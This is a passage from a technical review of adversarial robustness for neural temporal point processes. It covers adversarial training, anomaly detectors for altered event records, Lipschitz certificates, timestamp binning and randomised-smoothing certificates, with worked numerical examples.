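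This explains why marks gained no protection, but not why they became more vulnerable. Bosser and Ben Taieb note that following the average of conflicting time and mark gradients can do harm, so training that makes time forecasts more robust could harm mark forecasts. A model that depends less on exact times may also depend more on the order of marks, which PermTPP changes.

Neither explanation fits the other two defences very well. The momentum and RTS-D attacks also did little harm to marks on Health, yet training with them raised white-box mark accuracy by 11.0 and 6.5 points. The momentum attack is nearly the same as PGD, and models trained with the two were equally accurate without an attack, but their accuracy differed by 13 points under white-box PermTPP.

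If such a small difference in training can matter that much, a different random seed might too. PermTPP also trains its own networks against each model, and that training may have gone better against some models than others. The results show that PGD training's protection is unreliable, but one run per setting isn't enough to establish that it is harmful on Health.

### Training with PermTPP

Chakraborty and colleagues also used the game in the formula above to train a model against PermTPP, and compared it with models trained against the four older attacks. When PermTPP attacked all five models, the one trained against it kept the highest mark accuracy. Its time error was close to that of the model trained against RTS-P, and lower in the black-box case.

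The only evidence for this is a chart for Taobao, although the older defences had the most trouble on Health. The test also favours the winning model, which was trained on the same attack. PGD training looked just as good when tested against PGD. A fairer comparison would include attacks that none of the models had trained on, such as a false event at a random time.

Label leaking is a particular concern in adversarial training with PermTPP, because the attack can move the event to be forecast into the history. A model trained on such histories could learn to detect an out-of-place event and predict its mark. This would help against PermTPP but not in a live forecast, where the event has not happened yet.

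### Two defences from Khorshidi's thesis

Khorshidi's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness of Deep Temporal Point Processes*, also proposes defences for networks that predict event times. Two act during training, and a third detects altered sequences.

The first is adversarial training with "universal adversarial samples". In the usual sense of the term, a universal perturbation is a single change that harms the forecasts for many different inputs. With $X_n$ as the gaps in the $n$-th sequence and $J$ as the loss, it solves

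$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\sum_n J(\theta,\, X_n + \delta) .$$

For instance, the same $\delta$ might shorten the last gap in every sequence by 0.1 and lengthen the one before it. Once computed, it can be reused for many training steps, which avoids a separate search for each sequence. It also can't depend on what happens next in any particular sequence, so it leaks no outcomes and resembles what an attacker on a live forecast could do. But it is weaker than a change fitted to one sequence, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a fitted one.

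But Khorshidi and colleagues used "universal" for PGD in their 2022 paper, so the thesis may mean training on PGD examples, which takes more computation, as described above.

The second defence is "general point process domain-adopted" (GPDA) regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss to penalise some undesirable property of the model. According to the thesis's abstract, GPDA applies only to temporal point processes and needs no extra network or backward pass, so it would take far less computation than PGD training. The abstract doesn't say what GPDA penalises. My guess is that it could use a property such as the cumulative intensity between two events, which should average 1 under a correct model and can be checked from the model's output.

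The abstract gives no results for either defence, and Purdue University keeps the full text behind a login, so the claims about them remain unchecked. The abstract calls the model trained with GPDA "empirically robust", which means that it withstood the attacks in the experiments but doesn't imply a proof that it is safe. Khorshidi's talk, *Adversarial attacks and defense mechanisms against deep point processes*, makes the same distinction by requiring a statement of whether a defence covers specific attacks or all possible ones.

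### Defences for regularly sampled series

Researchers have done more work on defences for series measured at regular intervals. *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (Abdu-Aguye, 2025) covers networks that assign a label to a series. Liu and colleagues defended forecasting models, whose task is closer to that of a point process.

Their simplest defence is data augmentation, which multiplies each past value by a random factor close to 1 (standard deviation 0.1) during training. They also tried randomised smoothing, which averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input. The third defence, mini-max, is a game like the one for PermTPP, in which training alternates between the forecasting model and a version of the probabilistic attack.

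Unlike the players in Chakraborty and colleagues' game, the attacker and the model have different objectives. The attacker is trained to increase the expected squared error of the forecast, while the model is trained to increase the log-likelihood of the true values. Liu and colleagues assume no knowledge of which series a real attacker will target or how many it will alter, which is sensible because a defender would not know this. During training, they set the number of altered series to five out of ten.

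The table shows the weighted quantile loss (lower is better) without an attack and under the strongest version of the deterministic attack. That version may alter up to nine series and change each value by up to half of the largest past value.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Data augmentation | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| | Nine series | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
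| Electricity | None | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| | Nine series | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.750 |
| Taxi rides | None | 1.214 | 1.214 | 1.045 |
| | Nine series | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia views | None | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.233 |
| | Nine series | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.219 |

Mini-max gives the lowest loss under this attack on all four datasets. It removes nearly all the damage on road traffic but lowers the loss by only 9% on electricity. On Wikipedia views, it raises the loss by 42% when there is no attack. Data augmentation protects less but improves forecasts on three datasets when there is no attack. That improvement supports the suspicion that random noise could have produced some of the gains on unaltered Taobao sequences.

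The ranking is less clear against weaker attacks. When the probabilistic attack altered one electricity series, every defended model did worse than the undefended one. The ranking also depends on the measure. Under the deterministic attack on nine electricity series, mini-max had the lowest quantile loss, but the relative error of its average forecast was 1.25, compared with 1.01 without a defence. A defence could similarly improve an event model's likelihood but increase its time error.

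#### What would have to change for events

Data augmentation is easy to adapt to event sequences. Multiplying each gap by a random factor close to 1 keeps the gaps positive and the events in order. The shifts add up, however, so after 100 gaps of one unit each, the last event is typically about one unit early or late. Because this noise never changes the order or number of events, it doesn't train the model to handle swaps or insertions. Those require separate augmentation, such as swapping neighbouring events or adding false ones at random.

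Mini-max would take more work to adapt to event sequences. Its attacker learns a probability of altering each of ten fixed series, but the seventh event in one sequence does not correspond to the seventh in another. A network would have to use an event's time, mark and surrounding events to compute the probability of altering it. The limit on the number of altered series could become a limit on the number of altered events. The attacker would also need a way to add events and a rule, like the one in PermTPP, that keeps the timestamps in order.

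The attacker's separate goals would be worth keeping in training, because attacks on the likelihood sometimes improve time forecasts. A hospital that mainly needs to predict when the next event will happen could train its model against an attacker that directly tries to increase the time error.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack was not designed for it. Some defences leave the loss almost flat around each training example, so a gradient attack can fail even when harmful changes exist nearby. A fair test requires an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts the attack to it.

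The white-box tests by Chakraborty and colleagues meet part of this requirement. The attacker computed the perturbations on the defended model itself, so the remaining losses on Taobao measure the vulnerability that remains after the defence. But the attacker used the same methods as against an undefended model. Against a model that has become robust to false timestamps, for example, it could drop the time terms from its loss and concentrate on marks. It could also run PGD for more steps or from several random starting points.

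Liu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed their attacks for each defended model. On Wikipedia views, every version of the deterministic attack lowered the loss of the mini-max model, from 0.233 to between 0.147 and 0.219. An attack that followed this model's own gradients should usually have raised the loss, although results vary enough between runs that chance could also explain the drop. For GPDA, the abstract does not mention a test with recomputed attacks. Testing with random insertion would be useful, because it does not depend on gradients and a flat loss would not stop it.

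The training attacks of Chakraborty and colleagues also leave out inserted events, since they all keep the number of events constant. Even the best-defended Taobao model was therefore not trained against insertion, the easiest change for a trader, bank client or social media user to make.

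## Detecting altered event sequences

Adversarial training aims to make forecasts accurate even when the event history has been altered, whereas a detector is meant to flag such histories so that somebody can check the record before relying on the forecast. Detection rates also measure directly whether changes go unnoticed, while a small distance between the original and altered sequences is only a proxy for this.

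### Gaps that should look exponential

Most of these detectors use a property that all point processes share. If a model's probabilities are correct, the chance that the next event comes later than $t$ is $\exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\lambda^*(s)\,ds\right)$. Define the rescaled gap between two successive events as the integrated intensity between them:

$$w_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i}\lambda^*(s)\,ds .$$

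The integral grows with time, so $w_i$ exceeds $x$ exactly when the next event comes after the integral reaches $x$, which has probability $e^{-x}$. Rescaled gaps therefore follow the standard exponential distribution, which has mean 1, and are independent of each other. This holds for any correct model, whether a Hawkes process or a neural network. If the rescaled gaps don't fit this pattern, either the record is false or the model is wrong, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

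Suppose calls to a helpline arrive at a constant rate of 2 per hour, and a three-hour record lists calls at 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 hours. Multiplying each gap by the rate gives rescaled gaps of 0.4, 0.6, 1.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4, then 0.8 for the silence at the end. The longest is 1.6, and an exponential gap with mean 1 is longer than that about 20% of the time, so nothing looks wrong. If somebody moved all six calls into the last 36 minutes, at 2.4, 2.5 and so on up to 2.9, the first rescaled gap would be 4.8, and a gap at least that long has a probability of 0.8%.

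### Testing a whole sequence

In *Detecting anomalous event sequences with temporal point processes*, Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021) combine all the gaps into one score. With $V$ as the integrated intensity over the whole window and $N$ as the number of events, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} w_i^2 ,$$

where the sum includes the silences at both ends. For a correct model and a long window, $\psi$ is close to 2, the mean square of an exponential variable. Bunched or missing events raise it because they create long gaps, while extra or evenly spaced events lower it. The table applies the score to the helpline.

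| Record | $\psi$ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Six calls as recorded | 1.12 | −1.84 |
| Six calls evenly spaced | 0.86 | −1.84 |
| Six calls in the last 36 minutes | 3.88 | −1.84 |
| Calls at 1.3 and 1.4 deleted | 1.83 | −3.23 |

Genuine three-hour records would have an average score of 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.76, so only the bunched record stands out. Deleting a third of the calls leaves the score close to average, because three hours is too short for a reliable test. For records with an expected 100 events, the standard deviation falls to 0.28.

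The last column shows that the log-likelihood can fail badly as a test. At a constant rate $\lambda$, it equals $n\log\lambda - \lambda T$, which depends on the number of calls but not on their times. At one call per hour, $\log\lambda$ is zero, so the number of calls has no effect either.

Older tests also miss some alterations. One common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the rescaled event times with a uniform distribution and does not account for the number of events. Another compares the rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution. Deleting every event in the second half of a record leaves one very long gap, which changes this test's statistic very little. In a record with $V = 100$, the same deletion would raise $\psi$ from about 2 to about 26.

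Nobody knows the true intensity of real data, so Shchur and colleagues train a neural point process on normal sequences and use its intensity instead. Because that model is imperfect, they compare a new sequence's score with the scores of the training sequences rather than with the theoretical values. For marked data, they rescale the events of each mark with that mark's intensity and join the results end to end.

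One of their simulations has a server that sends work to two machines. When one machine fails, all its work goes to the other. The log-likelihood could not detect this failure at all. The two machines always have the same intensity, so an event adds the same amount to the log-likelihood whichever machine it comes from. The failure also does not change the distribution of the total number of events and their timing. The new score detected the failure perfectly even when it affected only 5% of the window, because the failed machine's own stream ends with a long period without events.

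They then ran tests on real event data. They injected faults into a demonstration web shop and tried to detect the affected 30-second pieces of its log. They also trained a model on earthquakes around San Mateo, California, and tried to detect sequences from other regions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that an anomalous sequence gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, which is 50% for guessing.

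| Anomaly | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on gaps | Log-likelihood | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of packets corrupted | 62.1 | 75.9 | 95.5 |
| 10% of packets corrupted | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| 1% of packets duplicated | 82.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Delays in the front end | 98.9 | 90.9 | 97.6 |
| Delays in all services | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.6 |
| Earthquakes, Anchorage | 79.7 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| Earthquakes, Aleutian Islands | 88.8 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
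| Earthquakes, another part of California | 98.7 | 96.9 | 92.6 |

The new score beat the log-likelihood in all nine scenarios with marks, including the simulated ones. Shchur and colleagues point out that no test can be the best for every anomaly. The score was weaker at detecting events that were too evenly spaced, which matters if an attacker smooths out a suspicious burst.

A detector with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when altered records are rare. If 10 of 10,000 records are altered and the detector's threshold flags 5% of genuine ones, an auditor has to check about 500 genuine records to find at most 10 altered ones.

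### Flagging single events

A score for a whole sequence doesn't show which event is wrong. Liu and Hauskrecht (2019), in *Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time*, score events individually to find those that should not be there and those that are missing.

Suppose genuine events have intensity $\lambda_0(t)$ and false ones arrive independently at a rate $\lambda_1$. If an event occurs at time $t$, the probability that it is false is

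$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0(t) + \lambda_1} .$$

The detector does not require the value of $\lambda_1$, the rate of false events. If this rate is constant, the events most likely to be false are those that occur when the genuine intensity is lowest. For missing events, the score is the intensity integrated over a period without events, which is again the rescaled gap. A threshold of 3 flags at most 5% of genuine gaps, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

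Liu and Hauskrecht tested this on intensive-care records with a version of Mei and Eisner's recurrent model. They looked for errors in the times of one kind of blood-clotting test and three medications. The model also used related events as context, such as a low potassium reading, which makes a dose of potassium chloride more likely. When they inserted and removed events at random, at a rate of about 10%, the AUC was 69% to 90% for inserted events and 75% to 83% for removed ones. Without context, the AUC for inserted potassium chloride doses fell from 88% to 84%. An employee who invents a dose might therefore also have to invent a laboratory result to justify it.

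They also applied the detector to the original records and checked the 24 most suspicious cases by hand against the patients' notes. Thirteen were clinically relevant, three probably were, and eight were false alarms. The detector did worse on unexpected events, which are the kind most attackers can produce, than on missing ones. Only four of the twelve unexpected events were clinically relevant, compared with nine of the twelve missing events. In two of the false alarms, both for calcium doses, the medication schedule had apparently changed.

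Because events cluster in a Hawkes process, the false event that most affects a forecast can also look the most normal. In the earlier Hawkes example, with genuine events at 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, a fake event at 2.9 raised the intensity at time 3 by 67%. The intensities at the three genuine events are 0.20, 0.49 and 0.86, while the intensity at the fake one is 1.18. If false events arrive at a rate of 0.05, the formula gives the genuine event at 1.0 a 20% chance of being false and the fake event a 4% chance, the lowest of the four.

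The formula fails here because it assumes that false events arrive independently of genuine ones, whereas an attacker can choose when the false events occur. Liu and Hauskrecht's upper limit on the proportion of false alarms among alarms for unexpected events relies on the same assumption. The 5% figure for genuine gaps does not depend on how an attacker behaves, but it requires an accurate model and an unaltered history.

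### Detectors trained against a generator

Both of these methods learn what normal sequences look like. Zhu, Yuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Adversarial Anomaly Detection for One-Class Event Data*, train on fraud alone, because privacy rules can prevent researchers from getting data on ordinary customers. A second network, the generator, supplies the missing "normal" sequences by producing counterfeits that resemble the fraud as closely as possible. With $\pi$ as the distribution of real fraud and $G(\varphi)$ as the generator's output, the two networks solve

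$$\min_{\varphi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,\ell(x;\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim G(\varphi)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\Big\} .$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood under a Hawkes process whose kernel is a neural network. Training the detector's weights $\theta$ makes $\ell$ higher for real fraud than for the counterfeits, and training the generator's weights $\varphi$ narrows the difference. A high log-likelihood therefore indicates fraud.

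The detector checks a card after every purchase and raises an alarm when the log-likelihood of the first $i$ purchases exceeds a threshold $\eta_i$, the average log-likelihood of the first $i$ events in the counterfeits. The threshold has to change with $i$ because the log-likelihood of a sequence is a sum over its events. Suppose each event contributes −2 on average in real fraud and −3 in the counterfeits. With a fixed threshold of −25, the detector would flag an average counterfeit after five events (−15) and miss an average fraud after twenty (−40). The moving threshold is −15 after five events and −60 after twenty, so the average fraud exceeds it both times, at −10 and −40.

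The method depends on the generator imitating fraud closely but imperfectly. If the counterfeits matched real fraud perfectly, the threshold would equal the average score of real fraud, and roughly half of the fraud would fall below it at any given purchase. The generator draws each gap and mark from a normal distribution, and this limitation helps keep the counterfeits distinct from real fraud.

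In a 2019 preprint, Zhu, Yuchi and colleagues tested a detector on 1,121 sequences of fraudulent transactions from a large American department store. The sequences have 21 transactions on average, each with a time, a place and an amount. In one of them, somebody used a stolen card twelve times in six days at stores from California to New England. The detector had a higher F1 score than four other methods and usually recognised fraud within ten transactions.

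The test's 5,000 "normal" sequences were simulated from Poisson processes, not drawn from real customers' purchases. Events in a Poisson process don't influence each other, while real customers also shop in bursts and return to the same stores. The detector may therefore have learned to separate clustered events from unclustered ones, and the test doesn't measure how often it would block an honest customer's card.

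The generator makes false normal sequences that look like fraud, so it does not reproduce a fraudster's attempts to make fraud look normal. A detector trained only on known fraud also does not learn to flag anything new. It would probably miss the extra purchases in Fursov and colleagues' attacks on bank models, because those purchases need not resemble a spending spree with a stolen card.

Khorshidi's thesis proposes a detector that also trains like a generative adversarial network (GAN), but only on clean sequences. It probably uses the GAN critic's score to decide whether a new sequence is genuine. Because training requires no examples of attacks, the detector isn't tied to a particular attack. But the critic learns to recognise the generator's mistakes, which may look quite different from an attacker's changes. The thesis's abstract describes the detector in one sentence and gives no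 detection rate.

### What the detectors have faced

| Detector | Training data | Anomalies in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shchur and colleagues | Normal sequences | Simulated changes, injected server faults, earthquakes from other regions |
| Liu and Hauskrecht | Mostly normal sequences | Random insertions and removals, odd entries in real hospital records |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fraud only | Simulated anomalies and real card fraud, compared with simulated normal sequences |
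| Khorshidi | Clean sequences | Not given in the abstract |

None of the first three detectors was tested against an attacker who computed changes to mislead a forecast. The card fraud comes closest, since thieves have a reason to avoid attention, but they were not reacting to this detector. In the attack papers, Khorshidi and colleagues deliberately changed or inserted event times, and Chakraborty and colleagues also changed the order of marks, but they report damage to forecasts and models, not detection rates.

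### Attackers who stay close to normal

The main weakness of all these detectors is that an attacker can choose changes that look ordinary. Delaying the newest event in the Hawkes example from time 2.5 to 2.9 raises the intensity at time 3 by 22%. The rescaled gap before that event grows from 0.53 to 0.83, but 44% of genuine gaps are longer than 0.83.

Many small changes can also escape a test that uses the whole sequence. Suppose an attacker lengthens each of 100 gaps in a Poisson process with rate 1 by 0.1, the limit in Khorshidi and colleagues' gradient attacks. The sum-of-squares score rises by about 0.01, compared with its natural standard deviation of 0.28. But no gap is then shorter than 0.1, which has a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, in a genuine record, so checking the shortest gap would reveal the change.

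An attacker who knew about this check could leave some short gaps alone and vary the changes to the others, with little loss of effect. With access to the detector, they could also add its score to the attack's loss as a penalty. The sum-of-squares score suits this well because it changes smoothly as events move, at least while their order stays the same. It also puts only one condition on 100 gaps, so the attacker has plenty of freedom. Using several secret tests would make evasion harder, but a fair evaluation should still assume that the attacker knows them all, as with any other defence.

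#### Damage leaves a trace

A successful attack can be easier to detect once the next genuine event arrives. Suppose an attack makes a model predict a constant rate of 5, but the true wait is 1.0. The rescaled gap is then 5, and the model gives a gap at least that long a probability of 0.7%. An attacker can make detection harder by changing the prediction less. If the attack raises the predicted intensity by only 10%, the rescaled gaps average 1.1 instead of 1, and it takes about 400 genuine events for the difference to reach two standard errors.

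The same reasoning applies to PermTPP, which tends to keep the timestamps and shuffle the marks. A test that ignores marks might miss this change, and one that rescales each mark's events separately is more likely to detect it. In the closest experiment, Shchur and colleagues swapped neuron labels in recordings of 50 neurons, and their score detected the altered recordings very well. But they swapped the labels throughout each recording, which is a much more regular change than moving selected events.

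Counting correct forecasts might work better against the strongest PermTPP attacks. On Taobao, the white-box attack lowers mark accuracy from 44% to 9%. Over 20 genuine events, the number of correct forecasts would fall from about nine to about two. An unattacked model would do that badly only about once in 700 times if its errors were independent. On Twitter, accuracy falls only from 60% to 56%, so counting would need about 450 events, or eleven sequences of average length, to show a difference of two standard errors.

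This kind of monitoring needs genuine outcomes to compare with the forecasts. A trader's fake orders don't stop the exchange from recording other people's trades, so those outcomes are available, though the alarm may come after the victim has traded on a bad forecast. But an employee who can rewrite a hospital record could also change the later entries to fit the false history.

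## What can be proved about sensitivity to timing

A defence that withstands every attack in an experiment may still fail against the next one. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a model's output by more than a stated amount. Adversarial training gives no such proof. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network can be hard to mislead even if nobody can prove it, and a certifiable network may be provably robust only to tiny perturbations. A certificate shows only that an output is stable, so a wrong forecast stays wrong throughout the certified range.

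### Lipschitz bounds

A common route to a certificate is a Lipschitz bound. A model with output $y$ has one if, for any two lists of times $t$ and $t'$ for the same events,

$$|y(t) - y(t')| \le L \sum_i |t_i - t'_i| .$$

The constant $L$ limits how much the output can change per unit of total shift.

In the Hawkes example, the slope of each event's contribution to the intensity never exceeds 0.8, so the intensity at time 3 has $L = 0.8$. An attacker with a total shift of 0.4 can change this intensity by at most 0.32, from 1.09 to between 0.77 and 1.41. Delaying the newest event by 0.4 raises it to 1.33, so the bound isn't far from what an attacker can achieve.

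The bound holds only while every event stays before time 3. If the attacker delays the newest event until just before time 3, the intensity is about 1.40. If the attacker delays it slightly past time 3, the event is no longer in the history and the intensity drops to 0.60. The intensity of any model that uses only past events can jump this way, so a certificate has to exclude shifts across the forecast time.

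The certificate for a predicted mark depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If each score changes by at most $L$ per unit of shift, the gap shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. For example, if $L = 0.5$ and the two most likely marks have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the prediction can't change until the total shift reaches 0.3.

In a long forecast, early errors also affect later events. *Moderate Deviations for Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2026) proves a bound for classical processes whose intensity is a function of the summed influences. The expected change in intensity, added up over time, is at most $L/(1-\rho)$ times the change in the outside input. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of that function, and $\rho$ must be below 1. In the Hawkes example, $L$ is 1 and $\rho$ is the branching ratio, 0.8, so the factor is 5. On average, delaying the newest event by 0.4 adds 0.24 directly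 triggered events after time 3, and therefore at most 1.2 events in total.

Useful Lipschitz constants are rarely available for neural networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but Brau and colleagues warn that it is usually far too pessimistic. In a recurrent network, the problem grows with the length of the history. If each event can enlarge an earlier disturbance by 10%, the bound for a disturbance to the first event grows by a factor of 117 over the next 50 events, and by more than $10^{20}$ over the next 499. If each event instead shrinks the disturbance by 10%, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 events, but by then the first event itself has almost no effect on the network's output. Standard attention layers have no finite constant over all possible inputs, so the Transformer Hawkes Process needs at least a limit on its inputs before such a bound can apply.

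### The price of telling two orders apart

A Lipschitz bound also limits how well a model can recognise the order of events. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Clocks*, derive this limit in two steps. Suppose an event of type a happens at time $t$ and one of type b at $t+\delta$. Swapping their types is the same as moving each event by $\delta$, a total shift of $2\delta$, so the output changes by at most $2L\delta$. A model that separates the two orders by a margin $m$ therefore needs

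$$\delta \ge \frac{m}{2L} .$$

With $L = 5$ and $m = 0.1$, the events must be at least 0.01 apart, which is 36 seconds if time is in hours. To separate events one second apart by the same margin, the model would need $L = 180$. The bound would then allow a one-minute shift of a single event to change the output by 3, which is no guarantee if the output is a probability.

This limits attacks that exploit order, such as PermTPP, when they swap events that are close together. But the total shift must be measured by tracking each event to its new time, so swapping the marks of two events counts as a shift even if the list of timestamps stays the same.

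#### Why gated networks jump

Many recurrent models have no finite $L$. Wang and colleagues consider any model that updates its state at each event and evolves it continuously in between. They prove that the state changes continuously as two events swap order only if applying the two updates in either order gives the same result.

Gated networks generally fail this condition. In an example from the paper, a type-a event changes the state $h$ to $\tanh(h+1)$, and a type-b event changes it to $\tanh(h-1)$. Starting from 0, a then b gives −0.234, while b then a gives 0.234. The difference remains even if the events are a microsecond apart. Mei and Eisner's model uses gated updates, so it should have similar jumps. No rule for ordering simultaneous events can remove them, and training with random timing errors can only shrink them by making the updates less dependent on order.

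An additive model, such as the basic Hawkes formula, has no jumps but can't in general represent interactions between ordered pairs of events. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a layer with three parts. The layer records each event in a fast memory, which it gradually copies into a delayed memory. When a new event arrives, the layer also adds the contents of the delayed memory to a third store. An event takes time to reach the delayed memory, so simultaneous events don't affect each other, and the effect of order grows smoothly with the time between events.

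In a numerical check, swapping two events 0.1 milliseconds apart changed the state of this layer by about 0.0004 and the state of a gated layer by 0.25. The new layer's proven Lipschitz constant grows with the number of events, since each event can interact with all the others. The largest change in 300 random tests was 0.9% of the bound this constant gives. An attacker might cause larger changes than random shifts do, but the bound is probably very loose for long sequences.

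Wang and colleagues tested the layer on hand gestures recorded by an event camera, spoken digits converted into spikes, and short voice commands. Its accuracy was 3.5 to 30.6 percentage points higher than that of an additive version. On voice commands, before its training had finished, it was 9 points less accurate than a conventional network. These figures all come from development data. The paper specifies attacks that shift timestamps by up to 5 milliseconds, but reports no results for them.

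### Timestamps in bins

Many systems divide time into bins and count the events in each. If the bins are 10 milliseconds wide, an event at 9.999 milliseconds falls in one bin and an event at 10.001 milliseconds falls in the next. Shifting an event by 0.002 milliseconds can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, a total change of 2. Any shift, however small, can have the same effect on an event close enough to the edge of a bin, so the counts have no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ with respect to event times.

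*On the Robustness-Resolution Tradeoff in Temporal Quantization of Event Streams* (Chowdhury, Sharmin and Ahmed, 2026) studies encoders that avoid the jump by dividing an event between bins. If an event exactly on a grid point counts fully for that point, two events on neighbouring grid points have codes that differ by a total of 2. The grid points are one bin width $\Delta$ apart, so the encoder's sensitivity must be at least $2/\Delta$. Linear interpolation achieves this minimum. With grid points at 10 and 20, an event at 12 counts 0.8 towards the first and 0.2 towards the second. Moving it to 13 changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, a total change of 0.2. Finer grids preserve more timing detail, but the same shift then changes the code more.

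The experiments tested both encoders with small convolutional networks on spoken digits, handwritten digits and hand gestures, all recorded as event streams. They shifted the timestamps at random by up to a tenth of a bin width.

| Data | Bin width | Accuracy, hard bins | Accuracy, interpolation | Changed predictions, hard bins | Changed predictions, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 10 ms | 83.6% | 85.2% | 3.42% | 0.88% |
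| Handwritten digits | 30 ms | 99.4% | 99.3% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Gestures | 100 ms | 95.5% | 95.2% | 0.51% | 0% |

Random shifts understate how much an attacker could change the counts in hard bins. If events are spread evenly within bins, random shifts of up to a tenth of a bin width move 5% of them across an edge. An attacker can choose the direction of each shift, and so can move all 20% that lie within a tenth of a bin width of an edge. The total change in the counts is then 0.4 per event, compared with at most 0.2 with interpolation. The difference is larger when records are rounded. If a hospital rounds times to the hour and a model uses hourly bins, every event lies on an edge, and making each one a second earlier moves all of them into the previous bin.

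Neither bound is enough to certify a prediction without a constant that limits how much the network's scores can change per unit change in the binned input. Suppose a recording has 1,000 events, the bins are 10 milliseconds wide, and each event can move by half a millisecond. The interpolated input can then change by up to 100 in total. If the top score's lead can fall by 0.01 per unit of input change, only predictions with a lead above 1 are certified.

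### Smoothing by random deletion

Lipschitz bounds on timestamps don't cover added or removed events. Randomised smoothing by deletion covers additions and removals, at least for text classifiers. The method makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each item in each copy with probability $p$, classifies the copies and takes the most common answer.

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and 80% of the copies give the right answer. If an attacker adds one item, 90% of the new copies don't contain it, and these have the same distribution as copies of the original. The right answer therefore keeps at least $0.9 \times 80\% = 72\%$ of the vote. Similar arguments cover the other edits. The table uses the fixed-rate formula from Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), *AdaptDel*, but leaves out a negligible term and assumes the vote share is known exactly.

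| Edit | Smallest possible vote share after $r$ edits | Edits that can't overturn the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Add items | $0.8 \times 0.9^r$ | 4 |
| Replace items | $0.9^r - 0.2$ | 3 |
| Remove items | $1 - 0.2/0.9^r$ | 8 |

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. However, the classifier receives only a tenth of each sequence. This does less harm with long texts, so AdaptDel deletes a larger share of their words. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the deletion rate for each range of lengths.

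Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four text datasets. The certified radius is the number of words an attacker can add, remove or replace without changing the prediction. The method estimates the vote from 4,000 copies, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence rather than certainty.

| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate: accuracy, mean radius | AdaptDel: accuracy, mean radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy, mean radius |
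|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (134) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN news (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14% to 32% over a fixed rate. The large gains come from AdaptDel+ on emails and news. Huang and colleagues also report certified regions that contain up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the radius, so this is an increase of only a few words in the radius. The paper's main results table mislabels the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows, but a later table identifies them correctly.

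#### Deleting events instead of words

An edit certificate would suit event sequences in one respect, because it would limit the number of falsified entries, which a Lipschitz bound doesn't. If each event is stored with its own timestamp, moving one event counts as one replacement, however far it moves.

But deleting 90% of the events makes the gaps between the remaining ones about ten times as long, so a model trained on full histories would infer a much lower rate. In the Hawkes example, 73% of the copies would contain no events. Averaging the formula's forecasts over all copies gives a 22% chance of an event between times 3 and 4, instead of 53%. The certificate is still valid, since one added event could only change this average to between 20% and 30%, but the forecast it applies to is poor.

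Training on thinned histories should help, because the model could learn that the true history has about ten times as many events as the thinned one, but it would not help where the forecast depends on one particular event. In the New York taxi data, pick-ups and drop-offs alternate, so the latest event almost determines the next mark, but only 10% of the thinned copies would contain that event. Replacing it with its opposite should change a good forecast, so no method can certify against this edit without losing the accuracy that comes from the alternation.

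### Smoothing a forecast distribution

A point process outputs a distribution, so a certificate has to measure how far that distribution can move. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) use the Wasserstein distance, the average difference between the quantiles of two distributions. They call a forecaster robust if every sufficiently small change to the input keeps this distance below a stated limit at each future step.

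Their method adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the past values, draws a forecast from each noisy copy and pools the results. With $G$ as the cumulative distribution of the pooled forecast, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, the Wasserstein distance per unit of a very small input change is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr .$$

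If the pooled forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, this equals $s/\sigma$. For $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of 0.01 in the input can move the quantiles by about 0.04 on average. More noise strengthens the guarantee but hides more of the input.

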